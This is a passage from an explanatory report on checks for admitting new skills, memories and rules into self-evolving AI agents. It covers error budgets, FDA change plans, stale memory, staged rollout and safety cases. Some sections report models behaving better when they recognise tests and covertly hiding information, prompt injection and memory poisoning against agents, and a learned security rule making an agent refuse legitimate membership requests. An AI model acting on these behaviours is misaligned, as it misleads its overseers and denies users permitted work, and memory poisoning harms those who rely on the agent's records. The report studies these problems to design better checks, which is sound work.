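| 0.001 | Tests with a total budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate tests at level 0.05 | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Tests with a total budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

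At the looser tolerance, the full rule eliminated the wrong commits and raised the final score by less than two points, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the condition that determines when a single check is worth running. Separate tests without a total budget did equally well with fewer evaluations. At the stricter tolerance, screening made no mistakes, so the full rule only added evaluations.

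In four artificial settings, wrong commits occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs under the full rule, with its total budget, and in 3.35% to 3.95% under separate tests without that budget. But the total budget required more evaluations and lowered the final score in all four settings. The loss was largest when real improvements were small. In one such setting, the full rule admitted 0.32 improvements per run instead of 1.30, and the system gained about a quarter as much.

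Nearly all the errors it avoided were commits that changed nothing. In each setting, separate tests led to a harmful commit in at most one of 2,000 runs. The rate of wrong commits also stayed far below 87%, because only about 12 of the 40 candidates in a run had no effect and screening removed all but about four of those. The test passed the remaining ones only about 1% of the time.

*PACE* (2026) argues for separate tests. It compares each candidate with the incumbent in a similar betting test, using the same significance level each time. A version that also corrected for the number of rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. The paper states that its method doesn't limit the chance of a wrong commit over a whole run. A total error budget therefore makes most sense where a single wrong commit could cause serious or lasting harm. If wrong commits mostly add useless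 skills that an operator can delete later, separate tests may be enough.

Wu and colleagues also applied the full rule to an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they made three copies of the current model and trained each one further at a different learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They chose the copy that did best on development images and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool.

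In the first round, the chosen copy gained 11.7 percentage points on the development images and 11.9 in the test. In the test, only the copy was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the system committed the copy. In the second round, the best copy gained 0.43 points on the development images, but in the test only the copy was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the system kept the incumbent. On 12,804 further images, the rejected copy was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. Choosing the best of three copies may partly explain the small development gain.

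Each test took about 32 seconds of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training. But two decisions provide little evidence about error rates over a long series, and a separate test at level 0.05 would also have rejected the second copy. Both tests drew on one pool of 49,968 images. This is a valid way to measure accuracy on that pool if each test uses new draws, but a system that learned from the results over many rounds could improve on the pool without improving on other images. An earlier run with 40 proposals adopted two changes, but the revised paper treats it as exploratory because the surviving evidence doesn't show that the changes passed a valid test.

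### Small declines that add up

The Statistical Gödel Machine requires every change to be an improvement, so it would reject a skill that is as accurate as the current one but costs half as much to run, unless the score includes cost. Many checks instead accept a candidate if it is worse than the current one by no more than a set margin. Repeated often enough, such a check can let a system get steadily worse. In drug trials this is called *bio-creep*, where each new drug is slightly less effective than the last and becomes the standard for the next trial.

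Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. They considered an update acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

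In one simulation, proposed updates alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other by 1.25, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each proposal only with the latest approved version admitted about nine updates in 200 rounds. Average sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Such a decline can happen even when every test is correct, because each update is within the margin allowed relative to the version before it.

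Comparing each proposal only with the original version prevents this, but a greatly improved model can then lose all its gains and still be approved because it matches the original. In a second simulation, where proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better, this policy ended with both measures at 74.9%, while policies that also considered later versions reached about 80%. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. In the first simulation, this approved about one update and kept both measures within about a point of where they started.

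SkillGLoW's tolerance of 0.02 also allows the score to fall somewhat from round to round, but it limits the total decline, because a new library can never score more than 0.02 below the agent's measured score without skills.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, originally approved only "locked" algorithms that couldn't change afterwards. Any later update needed a separate review. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe in advance which changes they expected to make and how they would keep the device safe and effective. If the FDA approved this *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer could release updates that followed it without further review.

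Such a plan is an admission check that a regulator approves once and a company then applies many times. The discussion paper didn't specify how the check should decide, so Feng and colleagues tried to fill that gap. Their simulations suggest that a plan should state how to test each update, which earlier versions it has to match, and how many wrong approvals are tolerable over a period. A company can release software updates far more easily than new drugs, so small declines in performance can add up sooner. It may also have commercial reasons to release an update that doesn't help patients, such as making it harder for competitors to compare their products with its own.

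### When the check stops admitting improvements

A lifetime error budget leaves less and less for each new test. Tests may eventually become so strict that they reject nearly every real improvement, a problem statisticians call *alpha-death*. Feng and colleagues avoid it by controlling errors only within a moving window, which covers 15 rounds in their simulations. When a test leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window to 0.2, but sets no limit over the device's lifetime.

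Even the windowed budget slowed down good updates. When the simulated manufacturer kept retraining its model on more data, average specificity over the whole period was 92.8% if every update was approved and 85.8% under the windowed budget, though both policies ended at about 95%. Feng and colleagues conclude that their automatic policies can't provide unlimited error control without a large loss of performance. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), adds that the error control assumes the data distribution doesn't change.

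Wu and colleagues also prove that the expected number of admissions is finite, even with an endless supply of real improvements, if the shares of the budget have a finite total and each attempt can gather only a limited amount of evidence. The proof doesn't establish when admissions will stop, and its upper limit for tests with up to 512 pairs is 2⁵¹²·δ admissions, far more than any system could reach. An operator who wants to keep admitting improvements should still plan to collect more evidence for later attempts.

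A check can also stop admitting improvements because the system is already good. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse a rule with two conditions. A candidate has to gain enough on tasks the agent was failing, and its results on tasks the agent was passing may change by at most d on average. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails and L the candidate's gain on those tasks, averaged over all tasks. The overall gain is then at least

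L − (1 − Z)·d

since in the worst case the whole permitted change is a loss. If the agent fails 20% of tasks, L is 0.06 and d is 0.05, the guaranteed gain is 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02, before any allowance for measurement error.

As the agent improves, fewer failures remain to be fixed. Suppose it fails only 10% of tasks, d is still 0.05 and the measurement error is 0.06. A candidate then needs L above 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.105, but even fixing every failure would give only 0.10. The rule can admit no more candidates, although the agent could still get better.

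Part of this ceiling exists because the rule counts the full permitted loss even for a candidate that harms nothing. Cai and colleagues show that a second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses, can admit improvements above the ceiling. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs any reliable check needs grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap to a perfect score. In the design they show to be sufficient, halving the gap requires about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs on each.

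They also tested how often a cautious check rejects good candidates. Agents proposed 288 changes to a program that solves data science problems. On tasks reserved for a later audit, 95 of the changes appeared to meet the required standard, though some may have done so by luck. The original check, which used 48 tasks, passed only two. One rejected change had an estimated gain of 0.146 on failed tasks, well above the required 0.05, but with so few tasks the true value could have been as low as 0.038. Fresh runs on the audit tasks later supported an overall gain of at least 0.056.

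Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds an error budget into a working programming agent. Each proposed change to the agent's harness receives a certificate, which records the decision and how much of the budget the change used. Attempt k gets a share of δ/[3.39·k·ln²(k + 1)]. These shares also add up to δ, but the thousandth attempt gets about six times as much as it would under Wu and colleagues' schedule. If the constant were 2 instead of 3.39, the shares would add up to 1.69δ and the guarantee would fail.

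The system tests the old and new harness on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It lowers this estimate further because a changed agent also changes the data used in later tests. It admits the change if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so it too could admit a series of slight declines. Sengupta takes the individual statistical methods from published work but does not prove that they remain safe in combination when the agent itself produces the candidates and the data.

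The gate admitted nothing in its only run, on 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Sengupta left it out of the full system because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other controllers together. The full system solved 34 problems, five more than a control run with all its methods switched off. But the gate's run solved seven more than the control, 36 in total, even though the two had the same configuration because the gate admitted nothing. The full system's lead of five could therefore easily be chance.

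## Defects an admission check misses, and staged admission

An error budget limits how often a system admits candidates that don't improve the check's score. A fault the score doesn't measure can pass every time, however strict the budget. The fifth premise also requires the check to keep working as conditions change, and a component can become faulty long after it has passed.

### Sound components that fail together

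Suppose one skill saves a summary of each customer complaint, including the customer's address, in a shared folder. Another skill publishes the files in that folder on the company's website every Friday. Each does what its description promises and would pass if tested alone, but together they publish customers' addresses.

To find such faults, the operator has to test the combined system, as a merge queue does for code, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A library of 50 skills contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If each test task uses five skills chosen at random, 500 tasks cover about 98% of the pairs but less than a quarter of the groups of three. Even a task that uses both complaint skills exposes the fault only if somebody then looks at the website.

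Restricting what skills can do together reduces the number of combinations to test. If software prevents every publishing skill from reading folders that hold customer data, nobody has to test those combinations.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), a system that reviews an agent's completed tasks and writes security rules based on the harmful ones. When they split a harmful outcome across several steps, SED's judge model detected it in all three cases. Three cases are little evidence, but the judge had an advantage over a check on single steps because it was given the whole sequence.

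A component can become harmful when an agent uses it in a new role. In a safety survey, Chen and colleagues note that the same content may be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and dangerous once an agent turns it into a rule. For example, a record that the company once paid an urgent invoice without a purchase order may be accurate, but an agent that turns it into a general procedure for paying invoices removes a safeguard. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a component when the system commits it and again when an agent reuses it. They also recommend tracking updates over time, because choices that each look reasonable can together gradually make the system less safe.

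### Components that go out of date

Li points out that skill libraries become outdated as tasks, tools, models and safety requirements change. Suppose somebody corrected the rainfall program so that it no longer counts a blank reading as a dry day. A year later, the weather service starts sending 0 instead of a blank when a reading is missing. The program again counts days with missing readings as dry, although nobody has edited it and the check it passed was correct at the time.

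An operator can record the tools and model used when each skill passed its tests, and repeat the tests when any of these change. This catches the weather service's new format if the service announces it. It doesn't help when an event makes a memory record outdated without any explicit reference to that record.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, present a system that checks records again before an agent uses them. In their example, an agent saves a travel plan and leaves a shared project. While it is away, its team replaces the hotel and the railway changes the departure time. The saved plan was accurate and is still relevant, but the agent can no longer act on all of it. When the agent returns, TRACE takes these steps:

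1. It combines the records saved at departure with a log of everything that has changed since.
2. It removes records that a later update explicitly replaces or revokes, and those whose period of validity has ended.
3. It searches for later events that may undermine a record without mentioning it. For instance, a new destination makes an old train recommendation useless. A separate step then checks each suspected conflict against the evidence.
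4. It checks whether the agent may use each remaining record, whether the record applies to the task and where it came from.
5. It selects a limited set of records that covers the agent's unfinished duties. If no set covers them, the agent starts with an empty memory or cannot return.

The researchers compared TRACE with simpler policies, including one that restores every saved record and one that discards them all. In one test, the old information was still valid in half the cases and outdated in the rest. The table gives the results with the model Qwen.

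| Policy | Valid information available | Invalid information rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Discard everything | 0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| TRACE | 96.0% | 98.8% | 94.3% |

TRACE was the only one of these policies that both kept valid records and rejected outdated ones, but the agent's answers were no better with it than with the others. The agent could evidently answer most questions without its old records. An operator who counted only correct answers would have preferred to discard the whole memory, which could be a serious mistake in work that depends on those records.

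The benefit was clearer in a test of implicit changes, like the new destination. With Qwen, TRACE scored 52.3%, compared with 30.0% for the best alternative in the main comparison. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the methods with lower token use. Without the search for implicit conflicts, its score fell to 26.5%. When updates stated explicitly what they replaced, TRACE brought no consistent gain.

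Checking at use also worked less well the longer an agent was away. In a smaller study of implicit changes, the score fell from 73.3% in the group with the shortest absences to 43.3% in the group with the longest. A system that revises its stored records as new information arrives scored 80.6% overall in that study, against 58.9% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens. Checking at use may therefore suit stores in which agents never need most records again, while revision may be worth the extra tokens for records that many tasks rely on.

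### What 300 clean trials prove

If a skill fails in 1% of runs, about 300 independent trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A skill that passes 300 trials could therefore still fail about 1% of the time, and an agent that uses it 10,000 times a month could see about 100 failures.

At the same 95% standard, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above approximately 3/*n*. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, assuming the operator doesn't change the skill.

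The trials also have to be independent. If the operator runs the same 30 tasks ten times each, the 300 successes are strong evidence about those tasks but much weaker evidence about others. If the fault depends entirely on the kind of task, the operator has in effect run only 30 trials, and the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Choosing harder tests is often better than running more of them. Suppose 2% of rainfall requests concern stations with missing readings and the program gets half of these wrong, so it fails on 1% of all requests. Three hundred random requests have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, while five requests about stations with missing readings have a 97% chance. To choose those five, however, the operator must already suspect that missing readings cause trouble.

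Tests can also miss faults because they are too short. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, it will take at least one in about 1% of ten-step tests and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. It failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that evaluation tasks should resemble real use in kind and in length.

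### A verifier that makes the same mistake

The model that writes the rainfall program may also write its tests. If it treats a day without a reading as dry, it will make the same mistake in the expected totals, and the program will pass.

Adding reviewers helps little if they all miss the same faults. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent. But if half of the faults each one misses are undetectable by any reviewer, and their other misses are independent, together they miss about 11%, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 10%. Using a different model as the reviewer may help, but models trained on similar text can share assumptions.

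Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion is more useful. For the rainfall program, the operator could compare the results with monthly totals from a national weather office. In the SED experiments, one model judged whether an episode was harmful, wrote the security rules and helped check them. But the main part of that check was ordinary software that looked for a missing condition in the rule. Noor and Jiang also tried to mislead the judge with ten false reports of harm. It rejected them all, apparently because it relied on the agent's actions and ignored unsupported claims.

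Independent evidence can reveal a fault only if it concerns that fault. A separate source of rainfall totals can expose a wrong sum, but no fact-check will find a trait that leaves no visible trace in the training data.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can pass a check because it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in 1% of tests. If further training teaches it to recognise 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05%. The new version looks 20 times safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

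In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models' written reasoning often mentioned that the task might be a test, and this awareness made covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, less frequent. Those models are now old, and more capable ones may recognise tests more easily.

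In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers measure test recognition during training and set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommended that developers hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Otherwise, training could reward the model for leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and developers would lose one of their best ways to notice that it suspects a test.

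Knowing how often a model recognises tests helps developers interpret its score. In the first example, a developer who knows that the model recognised 80% of tests can look at only the other 20%, where it misbehaved 5% of the time. This correction assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real tasks, and the estimate becomes unreliable when few of them are left. It is usually safer to build tests from real tasks and keep monitoring the model after admission.

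### A security rule that blocks legitimate work

Some checks measure whether a component prevents harm but not whether it also blocks legitimate actions. In Noor and Jiang's main experiment, hostile content led an agent to give an outsider access to a private group. SED correctly classified this as harmful and generated a rule to prevent it. The rule should have applied only to requests from untrusted content, but it often applied to every membership change, including changes that authorised users had requested.

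Before SED learned from this episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate membership tasks over ten runs. Afterwards it completed 18, and it refused at least one legitimate task in every run. SED still blocked all 60 attacks, and the agent still completed every unrelated task. A check that counted only blocked attacks would therefore have given the rule a perfect score, and so would a check that also included ordinary tasks, unless some of those tasks were membership requests.

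After later harmless use, success on the legitimate tasks returned to 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. The fault can also arise without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes misclassified legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a group, as harmful, and SED could then write a needless rule.

Noor and Jiang added a test that runs before SED saves a rule:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the same type as the attack.
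2. Software checks whether the rule takes account of who made the request, and a model judges whether the rule would block any of the eight.
3. If the rule is too broad, the model that wrote it narrows it, with at most two attempts.
4. SED saves the new rule if it still detects the original attack and no longer blocks too much. If neither attempt achieves both, SED saves the narrowest version that detects the attack and logs the problem.

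In a separate set of runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks without this test and 88% with it. Giving the rule-writing model an example of a similar but legitimate request worked about as well, raising the figure to 82%. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, the test raised success from 44% to 60%, while the example raised it to 72%. SED blocked every attack in these runs.

SED proposed 25 rules during the main trial of the new test. Fifteen were already narrow enough, nine became narrow enough after rewriting, and one stayed too broad. The agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even though the rule allowed it. An admission check should therefore include running the agent with the new rule, since reading the rule may not show how the agent will apply it.

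The experiments cover one defence and mostly one kind of task. Three other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, ignored the hostile content, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. But Noor and Jiang cite a similar pattern in another system, Membrane. When a fifth of the material Membrane learned from was hostile, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while its refusal rate for legitimate requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

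### Hostile content in memory

An attacker may also try to place false or harmful content in an agent's memory. A single stored record can affect many later tasks, whereas an ordinary attack has to reach the agent again in every session. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agent systems typically don't check what the model decides to save before storing it. Their attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two agent programs. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack.

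Existing filters look mainly for text that gives the agent instructions, and they miss hostile content that reads like an ordinary fact or a record of earlier work. A filter that checks only wording can't reliably tell a false record from a true one, so the operator also has to check the record's source and limit what the record can authorise.

A check must also cover every route into the store. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the security scanner in the agent program Hermes with 40 hostile items that arrived through the agent's own learning process, and the scanner blocked one. An operator who knew only that Hermes had a scanner might have assumed it protected the memory.

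### Admission in stages

Because no test before commit can find all these faults, an operator can let a component in gradually. Staged admission has four steps:

1. **Quarantine.** The operator stores the candidate where ordinary tasks can't retrieve it, and tests it there.
2. **Shadow running.** The candidate receives copies of real tasks, but nothing it produces has any effect. The operator compares its results with those of the incumbent.
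3. **Limited use.** The candidate handles a small share of real tasks, preferably ones in which mistakes are easy to notice and reverse.
4. **Promotion or removal.** If the results are good enough, the operator makes the candidate available for general use. Otherwise the operator removes it, along with anything it produced during the trial.

The component remains a candidate until the third step, when it starts to handle real tasks and a fault can do real harm.

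How long the trial should last depends on how rare a fault the operator wants to find. If a fault appears in a share *q* of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses:

| Trial uses | Chance of at least one occurrence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

Suppose users ask for rainfall totals 200 times a day. If the new program handles 5% of these requests, it takes 1,000 days to reach 10,000 uses. Shadow running can cover every request, so it takes 50 days to reach 10,000 and 150 days for 30,000. Replaying old requests in quarantine would be faster, but it wouldn't reveal faults caused by recent changes, such as a new data format.

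Giving a candidate fewer tasks limits the damage between the moment somebody notices a failure and the component's removal. Suppose a fault appears once in 100 uses, the system handles 10,000 tasks a day, and removal takes a day. About 100 more tasks go wrong before removal if the component is in full use, compared with about five if it handles 5% of tasks in a trial. The expected number of failures before somebody notices one stays the same, but they are spread over a longer time. Limited use also helps if the operator gives the candidate only tasks where a failure does little harm.

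OpenAI reports that it followed a similar sequence with its long-running model. During limited use, employees saw failures that the earlier evaluations had missed, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and gave users more control. It also reports that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. The company's account is an example of how a trial can improve the check that later candidates must pass.

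By November 2026, OpenAI had made this a general procedure with three stages, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Developers first train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to others. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the first stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it knows less about how the model will behave. Later it relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding system.

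### When a trial is not enough

A trial exposes faults by letting them occur. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses will occur, on average, three times in 30,000. Three failures may be acceptable if the fault produces a badly formatted report, but not if it sends a customer's savings to the wrong account. If even one failure is intolerable, the operator shouldn't rely on a trial to find the fault. Instead, a person can approve each payment, or the system can deny the skill access to payments.

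Shadow running prevents the direct harm but may also hide the fault. Suppose a payment skill pays twice when the bank's confirmation arrives late. In shadow running, the skill sends no payment and the bank sends no confirmation, so the mistake never happens. A simulated bank could reveal it, but only if someone thought to simulate a delay.

Trials are also much less effective when faults leave no visible sign. If users notice only one in ten occurrences of a one-in-10,000 fault, it takes about 300,000 uses to reach a 95% chance that somebody notices. By then the fault will have occurred about 30 times. The operator can make detection more likely by checking a sample of results against an independent source. Comparing the candidate with the incumbent also helps, unless both make the same mistake.

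Finally, a fault can spread during the trial through the records and skills that a candidate helps create. To prevent this, the operator can keep those records and skills in a separate store until the candidate is promoted, and delete the store if the candidate fails. But then other tasks can't use them during the trial, so the operator won't see how they affect later work.

### Safety cases before training continues

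A new model can cause harm during training, before there is a finished candidate to quarantine. After the network breach of September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (IT之家).

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed checking earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

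*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases to justify developing a system, including training it, as well as releasing it. But the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only once a model reached the "Critical" level of capability. The new proposal would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's measured capability.

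The safety case would cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how monitoring detects problems. Bu describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A second person looks for gaps in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new security flaw or other problem might invalidate the argument, the developer must be ready to pause every affected run immediately. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

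Developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to rely on the latest saved version, smaller training runs and tests of the safeguards. OpenAI had already done this in August, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Since the proposal covers continuing a run as well as starting one, a long run would become a form of staged admission, in which developers use evidence from each stage of training to decide whether to start the next.

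A larger run may still produce behaviour that no smaller run revealed. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company, so they can't replace checks at those stages.

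Preparing and acting on these arguments also takes time and computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Moving research to more secure systems had also delayed the company's work. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

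In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the proposal. He doubted it would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

Developers may find the delays of staged admission easier to accept if their competitors accept them too. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations to decide when a model reaches a threshold.

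Other developers would need to trust that measurement. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.
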